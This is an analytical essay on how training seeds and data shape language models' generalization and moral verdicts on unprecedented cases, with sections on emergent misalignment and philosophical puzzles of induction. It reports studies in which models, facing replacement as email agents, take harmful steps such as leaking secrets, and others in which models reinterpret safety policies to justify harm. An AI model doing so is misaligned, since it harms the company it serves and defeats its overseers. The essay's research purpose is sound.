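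The clearest difference between seeds is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which did not count as misaligned with either seed. Insecure code made its answers slightly worse than secure code did with one seed, and slightly better with the other. This difference has a z of about 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.005. Among 11 models, at least one p-value that small would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Two seeds per model are too few to tell how common such differences are.

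The seed may also influence when the harm appears. Schreiber and Goldstein tested versions of each model saved during about 40 steps of training and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, that version came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. They did the same with TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In one run of Llama-3.1-70B, truthfulness declined before the model had made measurable progress at writing insecure code, while in the other it didn't decline until the model had learned 93% of the task. These timings depend on when a difference becomes statistically significant, so noise in the tests can shift them. But a developer who plans to stop training before the harm appears can't rely on a step number from an earlier run.

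Harmless training data can also weaken a model's safeguards, by an amount that varies with the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated fine-tuning on harmless data with different seeds in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case. In the most extreme example, a Llama model with a billion weights scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. The random choice of words in the model's answers contributed to that gap.

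Most studies of emergent misalignment can't separate the effects of the seed from differences between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and 13 training datasets, but it has only one run for each of the 104 combinations because repeating them all with several seeds would have cost too much. It reports no clear relation between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. Without repeated runs, there is no way to tell how much of the variation between models is due to chance.

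### How much the starting model determines

Two studies from 2026 suggest that emergent misalignment follows a fairly regular pattern. If the starting model and the data largely determine the result, the fine-tuning seed has less effect on it.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which sets how the step size changes during training. They looked for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another run but gave much less harmful answers elsewhere. Such a pair would show that the training data do not determine the model's broader behaviour. They found no meaningful example, and the apparent differences shrank as they added test questions.

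This is evidence against strong underspecification, but it covers one model and one dataset. The researchers varied the schedule, and varying the seed might lead to different solutions. They also acknowledge that the runs could have ended in different minima of the loss that all produce misalignment. A strong bias towards one solution would explain the result. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues that models learn to be harmful in general more easily than on one subject only. Such a bias would push most runs in the same direction, as networks' bias towards simple functions does.

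Both studies also tried to predict which questions would draw harmful answers after fine-tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the model's internal activity on each question before the harmful fine-tuning accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation in the later scores.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a simpler measure, the distance of each of 822 test prompts from the centre of the training prompts in the starting model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after the harmful training. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before that training.

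The correlation of −0.73 overstates how predictable individual answers are, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts of similar distance, which removes much of the variation between single prompts. They also report the layer where the correlation was strongest, though many other layers showed the same pattern.

Neither study compared repeated runs with different seeds, and their results are compatible with some seed dependence. Two runs could give their most harmful answers to the same prompts but differ in how harmful those answers are, as the two runs of DeepSeek-V3.1 may have done. At least half of the variation in Zhang's scores is also unexplained, although some of it must be noise in the ratings.

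The starting model comes from a pretraining run with its own seed. If the starting model largely determines how fine-tuning generalizes, a different pretraining seed could change the result even when the fine-tuning seed hardly matters. In support of this, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that a model's pretraining run affects which requests it refuses far more than the seed of its later training does.

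A reward model's values also depend partly on its pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models built on Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The words they scored highest expressed different values, depending on the starting model. Training on the same preference data therefore doesn't guarantee the same values. Llama and Gemma come from different companies, so the experiment shows the influence of pretraining as a whole and can't isolate the effect of its seed.

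### Training that fits two later behaviours

Fine-tuning can also fail to determine which of two instructions a model will follow later. In one series of experiments, researchers trained models on prompts where two instructions require the same output, then tested them on prompts where the instructions conflict. They mostly used a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, which could already follow instructions well.

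In one experiment, every training prompt contained a tag telling the model to answer in English, and the example answers were in English. Both "follow the tag" and "always answer in English" fit these examples. After training, the model answered in English even when the tag asked for Spanish. When the researchers swapped the two languages, the model trained on Spanish answers still switched to English when the tag asked for it. They suggest this may be because Qwen had learned from much more English text than Spanish, but they don't find this explanation satisfying.

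Seemingly trivial wording changed the outcome in other cases:

| Instruction in training | Instruction in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | The model followed the new instruction |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | The model kept mentioning plants |

Nobody would have predicted these results from the training examples alone, but the researchers did find some regularities. A model that saw English, French and German tags in training later obeyed a Spanish one, perhaps because it could not do well in training without reading the tag. A model trained with tags for English, British English and Scottish English could do well without reading them, and it later ignored the Spanish tag. Similarly, the small grammar models learned the English rule reliably only when they saw enough different sentence structures.

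Changing the wording changes the data, not the seed. The researchers tested the seed separately by repeating several experiments ten times, with the training examples in a different order each time. The number of training steps before the model's behaviour changed varied between runs, and more in some experiments than in others. They concluded that a repeat could take up to about four times as long. A developer who always stops after the same number of steps could therefore get either behaviour, if that number falls within the range.

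The tests mostly concern languages, writing styles and topics, so they are only indirect evidence about values. But they show that further training can change how a large model behaves on other prompts, even if it behaves well on every training prompt both before and after. If a moral rule changed in this way, checking the training prompts would not reveal it.

### Moral tests with more than one run

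A direct test would be to train a model several times, give every run the same new moral cases, and compare the verdicts case by case. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest evidence on this question is total scores on moral tests. *C-VARC* (2025), a paper on training models with Chinese social norms, reports scores for three seeds on a Chinese test of moral judgment. With one kind of training data, Qwen3-8B scored 82.2%, 82.9% and 84.2%. With data generated from more concrete rules of conduct, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9%, 64.3% and 64.7%. This second kind of data raised the score with every seed, but for Llama the improvement ranged from 11.0 to 15.9 points.

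Totals like these reveal little about single verdicts, because runs with equal scores can still give different answers. The scores also measure only agreement with the test's answer key, so they can't show how a model answers questions that have no accepted answer.

Cost is one reason for the gap. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which examines an additional training stage meant to instil values, relies on a single trained model for most of its results, because testing one model many times costs far less than training it again. Repeated testing can show precisely how that model behaves, including how often its own verdicts vary, but it can't show what verdicts another seed would have produced.

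## Does the finding carry over to moral verdicts on unprecedented cases?

The finding probably carries over to some cases, but the support for this is an argument, as no experiment has tested it directly. The argument's weakest premise is that training selects only by chance among moral rules that fit the data equally well. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, which narrows the choice of rules, though probably not to a single one for every new case. Unlike the grammar and image tests, moral verdicts often have no agreed answer to check them against.

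### The argument

1. Moral training data fix a model's verdicts on familiar cases.
2. Several rules fit those verdicts equally well.
3. On some unprecedented cases, these rules lead to different verdicts.
4. Nothing else in training selects one of the rules.
5. Therefore, the model's verdict on those cases depends on the seed.

A rule here is any consistent pattern that links the features of a case to a verdict. A network can follow a rule without storing it in words. All runs of a pipeline share the data, the architecture and the settings, so if none of these selects a rule, only the random draws can.

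Premise 1 is only roughly true. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a quarrel from another point of view changed about a quarter of models' verdicts. But this doesn't weaken the conclusion, because if training doesn't fully determine verdicts even on familiar cases, the seed can influence them more.

Premise 4 is stronger than the argument needs. Suppose training makes one rule more likely but not certain, so that a share p of runs learn it and the rest learn a rival. The verdict still depends on the seed unless p is 0 or 1. With p = 0.95, two runs picked at random give opposite verdicts with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%.

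### Two rules for a digital mind

Suppose a model learns from verdicts on harming things for fun. It is wrong to kick a dog, but there is nothing wrong with trampling grass or smashing a stone. In these data, every being that can suffer is also a living organism. The new case concerns a digital mind, a program running on a computer, and the question stipulates that it can suffer. Is it wrong to torment it for fun? Two rules fit the data:

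- Rule A: harming something for fun is wrong if it can suffer.
- Rule B: harming something for fun is wrong if it can suffer and is a living organism.

| Case | Can suffer | Living organism | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| Grass | No | Yes | Permissible | Permissible |
| Stone | No | No | Permissible | Permissible |
| Digital mind | Yes | No | Wrong | Permissible |

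Two yes-or-no features can occur in four combinations, and the data contain three of them. That leaves exactly two rules, one for each possible verdict on the fourth. A million more examples about dogs, cats and stones would leave the same two. In general, if there are n such features and the data contain m of their 2ⁿ combinations, the number of rules that fit is

2^(2ⁿ − m).

If each case is described by ten yes-or-no features, and the data include all but 24 of the 1,024 possible combinations, about 17 million rules fit the data. Most of them follow no pattern on the missing combinations, and a network would be unlikely to learn them. But the argument holds as long as the network might learn at least two of the rules that fit.

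The stipulation matters because people also disagree about whether a program could suffer. One run might call the tormenting permissible because it follows rule B, and another because it treats the suffering as fictional. Only the first verdict reflects a moral rule, so a tester would also have to ask each run whether the program in the case really suffers.

Real models are trained on philosophy and fiction about digital minds, so this case isn't strictly unprecedented for them. It is a simple stand-in for cases nobody has written about yet.

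### New mixtures of familiar features

Someone might object to premise 3 that the digital mind combines two familiar features, suffering and not being alive. If a model has learned what each feature contributes, it can add up the contributions. Let s be 1 if the being can suffer and 0 otherwise, let l be 1 if it is a living organism and 0 otherwise, and let the score v be 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "permissible". A rule that only adds contributions has the form

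v = a + bs + cl.

The stone gives a = 0. The grass gives a + c = 0, so c = 0. The dog gives a + b + c = 1, so b = 1. The digital mind therefore scores a + b = 1, which means "wrong", so every run that learned an additive rule would agree with rule A.

The result changes if suffering can count differently in a living organism. We then need a fourth term:

v = a + bs + cl + dsl.

Here a and c are still 0, but the dog example now requires only that b + d = 1. The digital mind's score is b, which the training data don't determine. Since s and sl are equal in every training example, they behave like the two matching features in the earlier two-weight model, where the starting weights determine how the total is divided. Neural networks can represent such interactions, so a case made up of familiar features can still lack a determinate verdict.

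Philosophers have long disputed whether moral features interact in this way. Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a reason for an act in one case can be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The humour is normally a reason to make the remark, but may be no reason if the remark is also offensive. Holists call a receptive audience an enabler, a background condition that lets the humour count as a reason without being a reason itself. Under rule B, being alive is the enabler that lets suffering count. If holism is true, a thousand verdicts about living dogs don't show whether suffering would matter in something that isn't alive.

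Holism is the best-known argument for moral particularism, a family of views that give principles a small role in morality or none. Richard Holton's version bears most directly on training. He holds that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. On this view, no list of principles a developer could write down would settle every new case. Dancy instead claims that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles.

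Generalists, who defend moral principles, reply that holism is compatible with a finite moral code because the code can list the enablers and exceptions. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge add that people could judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of considerations, modified in regular ways, determined the answers. Uri Leibowitz, who is more sympathetic to particularism, regards moral wisdom as a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in completely new circumstances.

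Even if a complete moral code exists and includes rule A, no training example would correct a run that learned rule B instead. Premise 3 therefore doesn't depend on which side is right in the dispute about principles.

Neural networks have played a small part in that dispute. Critics said that particularists couldn't explain how anyone learns moral concepts from examples, since the examples must have something in common. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy argued that this does not follow. He also suggested that neural networks could help explain how someone might classify situations without principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, which uses small networks trained on moral cases, raises doubts about this suggestion. With or without principles, a learner extends its verdicts to new cases by some measure of similarity. Whether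 a digital mind in pain is closer to a dog in pain or to a stone depends on the measure.

### Reasons as well as verdicts

A stronger objection is that language models learn from reasons as well as verdicts. Their training data includes explanations that cruelty to animals is wrong because it hurts the animals, and such reasons seem to favour rule A. If so, something other than chance determines which rule a model learns, and premise 4 is false.

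There is good experimental evidence that explanations can do this. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other's by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations expressing these preferences. The preferences themselves fit a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

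This experiment supports premise 2, because one set of examples was compatible with two values. It is also strong evidence against the strict form of premise 4, because the documents determined which value the model learned. Li and colleagues report averages over four seeds, which don't show how often two runs gave different answers to the same question.

A more realistic test gave similar results. In it, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking secrets. The fine-tuning data contained only simple conversations. Together, the explanatory documents and the fine-tuning cut the average rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model with 32 billion weights, and from 54% to 7% in another of the same size. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included written-out reasoning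 left the rates at 48% and 14%.

Other results are less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, models read documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems at an intermediate stage of training. The effects tended to disappear after reasoning training, and models given either kind of document scored about the same on more realistic chat and agent tests. A follow-up to Li's work on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, found that fine-tuning on example conversations instilled traits that held up in unfamiliar situations, and that teaching reasons could help. Explanations can thus determine how a model generalizes, but not under every training recipe.

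Not everything that influences a model's values is a moral reason. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes models that first learned compassion for animals from documents and were then trained on other subjects. Those trained on coding examples showed more compassion than those trained on general helpful answers, in every language tested. A feature of the data with no obvious bearing on animals therefore affected how much compassion the models showed. That is a reason to doubt premise 4, but it hardly makes the resulting verdicts less arbitrary.

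Stated reasons also leave some room for interpretation. Saul Kripke made the general point in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains his example. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, you should have answered 5. All your past sums fit both functions because, in Kripke's words, "I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

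Even if you learned a general method and not just a list of sums, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the method, because you learned those from a finite number of uses too. The reason "it is wrong because it hurts" can be reinterpreted in the same way. A model learns "hurts" almost entirely from text about people and animals, and these uses fit both "causes pain" and "causes pain in a living body". Adding the reason to the training data makes rule A more likely, but the model can still arrive at rule B by reading "hurts" in the narrower sense.

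Kripke's sceptic wants to show more than this. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* sets out the argument in two premises: no fact about me determines that I mean addition and not quaddition, and if no fact determines it, I don't mean addition. The conclusion would hold even for someone who knew everything about their own past and mind. Seed dependence only leaves open, before training, which probabilities a run will end up with. Once trained, a network has definite probabilities for its answers to 68 + 57 and to the question about the digital mind, and anyone can measure them.

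Kripke argued that how a person is disposed to answer can't settle how they ought to answer, because people are disposed to make mistakes. Likewise, measuring a network's verdict doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

Trained networks do produce milder versions of the sceptic's absurd function. In the addition experiments by Zhao's team, some networks could add longer numbers than those in training and others couldn't. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses Kripke's puzzle to examine how researchers should test whether a model has learned a rule that extends beyond its training cases.

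Moral cases also pose a more ordinary difficulty, because the training texts contain conflicting views. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, which favours rule A. Other writers tie moral standing to life, species membership or relationships. Since the texts include good arguments for several rules, a model's verdict on a new case depends on how much weight each argument gets. Familiar cases do little to determine this, because the writers mostly agree on them.

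### Simplicity and "grue"

Networks tend to learn simple functions, so nearly every run might learn rule A if it is simpler than rule B. Rule A has one condition and rule B has two, but those counts depend on the vocabulary used to state the rules.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983, first published in 1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which past regularities justify a prediction, since "you can find them anywhere." He invented the word "grue" for objects that are either observed before a certain future time t and green, or not observed before t and blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they give different predictions about emeralds first examined after t.

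*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, explains why "grue" can't be dismissed as more complicated than "green" just because its definition mentions a time. Suppose "bleen" is the reverse of "grue", so that it covers blue things observed before t and green things not observed before then. For someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", a green object is one that is grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, so the definition of "green" is the one that mentions a time.

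Which moral rule looks simpler also depends on the vocabulary. If we call suffering in a living organism "organic pain" and suffering in anything else "inorganic pain", then Rule B has one condition, that the harm causes organic pain. Rule A now has two alternatives, that the harm causes organic pain or that it causes inorganic pain. A network whose training data included suffering only in organisms may have formed a single internal feature that responds to organic pain, so we can't tell which rule is simpler for the network by counting words in English.

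Aaronson responds to the riddle by saying that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect to make bad predictions. This is sensible for emeralds, whose colour doesn't depend on when someone looks at them. But in the case of the digital mind, the disagreement is about whether "pain" or "organic pain" follows the moral grain of the world.

Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have often used "green" and not "grue" to make predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which applies the riddle to neural networks, points out that this history might be an arbitrary accident. Language models inherit the entrenched words from human text, so we would expect the model from every run to predict green emeralds. The entrenchment of "pain" is less helpful, since people have rarely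 needed to decide whether the word implies a living body. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that disposing of "grue" alone doesn't solve the riddle, because similar problems arise for other concepts.

A preference for simple rules is still a good reason to expect seeds to split unevenly between rules. In the larger experiment with multiplication tables, networks favoured one group, but some seeds led to the other. Nobody has measured which moral rules are simple for networks, so we can't predict how strong the preference would be or which rules it would favour.

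### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might also select a rule. In a run that initially leans towards rule B, the reasoning could include the case of a person whose neurons a surgeon replaces, one by one, with electronic parts that do the same job. It would be odd if the person's pain stopped mattering at some point in the series. If this example came up in every run and carried the same weight, the runs might all arrive at rule A, whichever rule they leaned towards at first.

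Models seem to have a fair amount of moral consistency to draw on. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used a method that searches for moral labels that are consistent with one another by the model's own judgment, without using human labels. On two standard benchmarks, the method did better than asking pretrained models or chatbots directly. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels worked at least as well as fine-tuning on human ones.

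However, rules A and B each give a consistent set of verdicts, so coherence is no reason to prefer one over the other. An argument like the one about the neurons shows that certain claims can't all be true, but not which of them to give up. One training run may lead to the verdict that digital pain matters, while another may preserve the claim that only organisms count and lead to the verdict that the patient's moral standing fades as the surgeon proceeds.

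A model's reasoning can also justify a conclusion it was already likely to reach. When Li and colleagues trained models on a document that gave rules without explanations, the models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. Adding explanations reduced this misuse from 20% to 2% for one model and from 6% to 0% for the other. Adding more detailed rules reduced it less, to 12% and 2%. How a model reasons therefore depends on its training, and may vary with the seed.

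Reasoning might make runs more alike. In OpenAI's experiment, training in reasoning mostly erased the effect of a large, deliberate difference in what the models had read, so it might also erase the effects of small, accidental differences. But the experiment didn't compare seeds or test unprecedented moral questions, so this remains speculation.

### Are people in the same position?

People also learn morality from a limited number of cases. Parents correct a child who pulls the cat's tail, but no upbringing includes every situation the child will later have to judge. The first three premises therefore apply to people too. Adults who agree about how to treat cats do disagree about digital minds.

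Some of the influences that narrow how people generalize have no close counterpart in a network. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, we notice what green things have in common because recognising them was useful to our ancestors. Inherited tendencies to feel sympathy may guide moral learning in a similar way, though they developed in a world without digital minds. People also keep learning from arguments and experience throughout their lives, while a network's weights usually stay fixed after release.

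Another difference is that a developer can train the same network again, while no one can raise the same child twice from birth with the same experiences but different chance events.

Training a model repeatedly with different seeds lets us count how often it learns a rival rule that philosophers raise only as a possibility. Nobody expects blue emeralds, and Kripke called his own sceptic's hypothesis "absolutely wild". If 1,000 runs all followed rule A, we would have similarly little reason to worry about rule B, at least for that pipeline. If 300 of them followed rule B, we would have to take it seriously. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher who draws on the same puzzles, overlooks this distinction when he calls AI alignment "a fool's errand" in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025). If the mere existence of endless rival rules showed that we can't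 rely on AI, it would also show that we can't rely on people, whom we often have good reason to trust.

When two people reach opposite verdicts, one of them may have relevant experience that the other lacks. That can't explain a disagreement between two runs trained on the same examples. One run may still be more competent, as some of the BERT runs were on the HANS sentences.

Finally, accidents of upbringing differ from person to person, so a population includes people with many moral outlooks, who can challenge one another. A developer, however, usually chooses the model from one training run and deploys it to millions of users. If that model happened to learn rule B, the same accident would affect every conversation it had about digital minds.

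### The missing answer key

Researchers knew which runs had gone wrong on HANS because English grammar determines which of the inferences are valid. The correct labels in ObjectNet were also known, because people had photographed objects they positioned themselves, such as a chair on its side. A few labels in such datasets are doubtful, but people who speak the language or look at the object can usually settle them.

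There is no accepted verdict on the digital mind to use as a label. Alizadeh and colleagues think reliable moral labels are hard to construct in general, because people hold different moral theories and have widespread biases. The problem is worse for unprecedented cases, because most people have not yet formed a view on them.

Waiting doesn't settle moral verdicts on unprecedented cases the way it settles predictions. The later course of an epidemic shows which forecast was right, and looking at emeralds after time t shows whether they are still green. People may one day agree about digital minds, but that would only show that opinions had changed, and people have agreed on moral mistakes before, as in societies that accepted slavery.

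The lack of an answer key also affects contrastive tests. When a tester replaces "he" with "she" in a sentence about a doctor, we know that the answer should stay the same. But people disagree about whether a verdict should stay the same when a tester replaces a living animal with a digital mind that suffers equally. This second kind of test can show that two runs differ, but not which of them has failed.

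How bad such a difference is depends partly on what moral truth is like. If there is a right answer and the runs split 70% to 30%, at least 30% of them must be mistaken, even if nobody knows which side is wrong. The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended an error theory, on which moral judgments ascribe properties that nothing has. If he was right, "wrong" is never true of anything, including kicking dogs, and no run could apply the word more accurately than another.

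An intermediate possibility is that familiar moral questions have answers but some new ones don't, because our moral concepts don't extend that far. In that case, any confident verdict on those new questions would be a mistake, and a run that treated them as unsettled would do better than one that followed either rule. Whichever view is right, the verdict can still have consequences. If a company relies on a model's advice about how to treat digital minds, the seed may affect what happens to them.

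Researchers can partly avoid the problem by scoring how a model reasons. *Helpfulness Hurts* does this with MORU, a test whose 16 dimensions cover topics such as novel entities and the welfare of AI systems. General helpfulness training made models more willing to acknowledge uncertainty but weakened other parts of their moral reasoning. Such a test can identify careless or overconfident answers to questions with no agreed verdict. But models from two runs could reason carefully, acknowledge the same uncertainties and earn equal scores, yet one could recommend protecting the digital mind and the other recommend no protection.

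## If all runs agree on a moral verdict, is it likely to be right?

Agreement between runs shows that a verdict is stable, but the verdict can still be wrong. Runs of the same pipeline share their data, design and labellers, so a fault in any of these can make all of them wrong. Disagreement is more conclusive, because if a question has a single right answer, some of the runs must be wrong.

### What disagreement proves

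Suppose a share p of runs answers "yes" to a moral question, the rest answer "no", and exactly one of these answers is right. The share of runs that are wrong is then either p or 1 − p. Even without knowing which, we can conclude that it is at least

min(p, 1 − p).

The same reasoning works for a whole set of cases. If the minority averages 10% of the runs per case, the average run is wrong on at least 10% of the cases. A cruder version needs only two runs. Whenever they disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. A developer can calculate these minimums without knowing the right answers, but the true error rate may be much higher. For the BERT runs, the 7% disagreement on MNLI gives a minimum of 3.5%, far below their actual error rate of 16%.

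When all the runs agree, p is 0 or 1, so the minimum share of wrong runs is zero. The runs may all be right or all be wrong, and no similar formula puts an upper limit on the share that are wrong.

### What agreement between n runs proves

Agreement does tell us how other runs of the pipeline would probably answer. Let q be the share of all possible runs that would dissent from a verdict. The probability that n randomly seeded runs include no dissenter is (1 − q)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, unanimity would be a surprising result, so n agreeing runs let us conclude with 95% confidence that

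q < 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Agreeing runs | Upper limit on the share of dissenting runs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even 20 unanimous runs are therefore compatible with one run in eight giving the opposite verdict.

The limit applies only to the source of randomness that the testers varied. If all 100 runs start from one pretrained model, the limit covers changes in the fine-tuning seed but not the pretraining seed. It also holds only if the testers choose the case in advance. If they try 1,000 cases and keep the unanimous ones, these will probably include some on which many other runs would give a different verdict.

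The formula contains nothing about correctness. If every run had answered "permissible" instead of "wrong", the limit would be the same.

### When 100 runs are wrong together

The BERT runs show how often runs can agree on a wrong answer, because their task had labels. On 7,052 of the 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, either all 100 runs matched the label or none did. None matched it on 526 of those 7,052 pairs (7.5%). There were three possible answers, so the runs may have split between two wrong ones on some of the 526 pairs. This means that at most 7.5% of strictly unanimous answers disagreed with the label. Some of the labels are also doubtful.

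A shared heuristic explains some of the errors. In one premise, a man leaves a horse called Whitebelly behind and borrows another, Gray Cloud, from his uncle. The hypothesis swaps the horses, and every run got the pair wrong. McCoy and colleagues see such cases as further evidence of the lexical overlap heuristic, because the two sentences contain nearly the same words. Other errors are harder to explain. For example, no run predicted "entailment" for "Clearly, yes" and "Obviously, the answer is yes", although the first plainly implies the second.

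Agreement was nonetheless a good sign on these familiar sentences. On the 2,763 pairs where some runs matched the label and others didn't, the average run was wrong about 38% of the time, five times as often as on the rest. But on the passive sentences in the HANS stress test, average accuracy was 1%, so the runs agreed almost completely and were almost all wrong. The reliability of agreement on familiar sentences was therefore a very poor guide to its reliability on the passive ones.

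### Why a jury of runs doesn't help

A famous theorem seems to support trust in agreement. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem has two premises:

- Whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.
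- Every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.

The probability that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Unanimity would be even stronger evidence. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand and 20 such voters all gave the same answer, the odds that they were right would be more than 3,000 to one.

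Training runs don't satisfy the first premise, even though no run influences another. Jurors who vote by secret ballot don't influence one another's votes either, but if they have all heard the same convincing liar, they will tend to make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several influences that jurors can share, including evidence, concepts and methods, and surroundings such as a noisy room. Runs of one pipeline learn from the same texts, use the same architecture and receive ratings from the same labellers. If a developer trained 100 networks on the moral writing of a society that took slavery for granted, we would expect nearly all of them to approve of slavery.

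An example shows how much a common cause matters. Suppose there are 1,000 new yes-or-no moral questions. On 800 of them, the training data favour the right answer, and each run is right with probability 0.9. On the other 200, the data mislead, perhaps because the labellers shared a prejudice, and each run is right with probability 0.1. Each run therefore averages 74% accuracy. The table compares the probability that a unanimous answer is right in this example with the probability for independent voters with the same 74% accuracy.

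| Runs that agree | With the common cause | If the runs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 89.0% |
| 3 | 79.9% | 95.8% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 80.0% | over 99.9999% |

Agreement raises the probability of a correct verdict from 74% to 80%, and most of that gain comes from the second run. After that, more runs only confirm which verdict the data favor, and the data favor the wrong verdict on a fifth of the questions. If they favored the wrong verdict on 60% of the questions, unanimous verdicts would be right only 40% of the time.

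If we hold the common causes fixed by considering a single pipeline and a single question, only the seeds vary, so the runs are independent. But the theorem's second premise, competence, can then fail. On a question where the data mislead, each run is probably wrong, and adding runs makes a wrong majority more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. A revised theorem allows for misleading circumstances, provided that voters are more often competent than not. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side, which is 80% in the example.

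Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence, and which one applies depends on what the voters have in common. Models from different companies have less in common than runs of one pipeline, but they still learn largely from human writing and have broadly similar moral profiles, so we can't treat them as independent voters either.

### Could the verdict easily have been different?

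Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have a more exact way to describe the value of stability. They call a belief safe (in a sense unrelated to AI safety) if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. Here the belief is that of a person who accepts a verdict because a model gave it, so it doesn't matter whether networks have beliefs.

Duncan Pritchard's version of the safety condition, quoted in *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012), requires a known belief to be true in "nearly all, if not all, nearby possible worlds" in which the person forms it in the same way. A nearby world is a way things could easily have gone. For Ernest Sosa, a belief is safe if the person would not easily have held it without its being true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* lists Pritchard, Sosa and Timothy Williamson as the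 leading defenders of the view that knowledge requires safety.

Robert Nozick proposed a different requirement, sensitivity: if the belief had been false, the person would not have held it. He added that the person's method must stay the same in the imagined case. Suppose a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, her family would have kept him at home and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. That doesn't count against her actual belief, because she formed it by looking at him, not by relying on what her family said.

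*Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras, 2019) explains that a true belief can be unsafe for two reasons. Either the facts could easily have been different while the belief stayed the same, or the belief could easily have been different while the facts stayed the same. Many philosophers hold that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect. If so, a basic moral truth, such as "it is wrong to torment anything that can suffer" (if that is one), holds in every possible situation, and a true belief in it can be unsafe only because the person could easily have believed something else.

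Retraining with a new seed keeps the method and changes an accident, so it tests whether the same method could easily have led to a different verdict. Nearly every seed could lead to the same verdict whether it is true or false, so repeated training can't distinguish a stable truth from a stable error. Agreement supports only the conditional claim that the verdict is safe if it is true, where "safe" means that the method could not easily have led to a false belief. A false belief is never safe, since it is false in the actual world.

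Clarke-Doane and Baras describe someone who learns that they took a pill that unpredictably causes either a certain belief or its opposite. The discovery is no evidence that the belief is false, but it seems to remove the person's justification for holding it. A model's owner who learns that half of all seeds lead to the opposite verdict is in a similar position.

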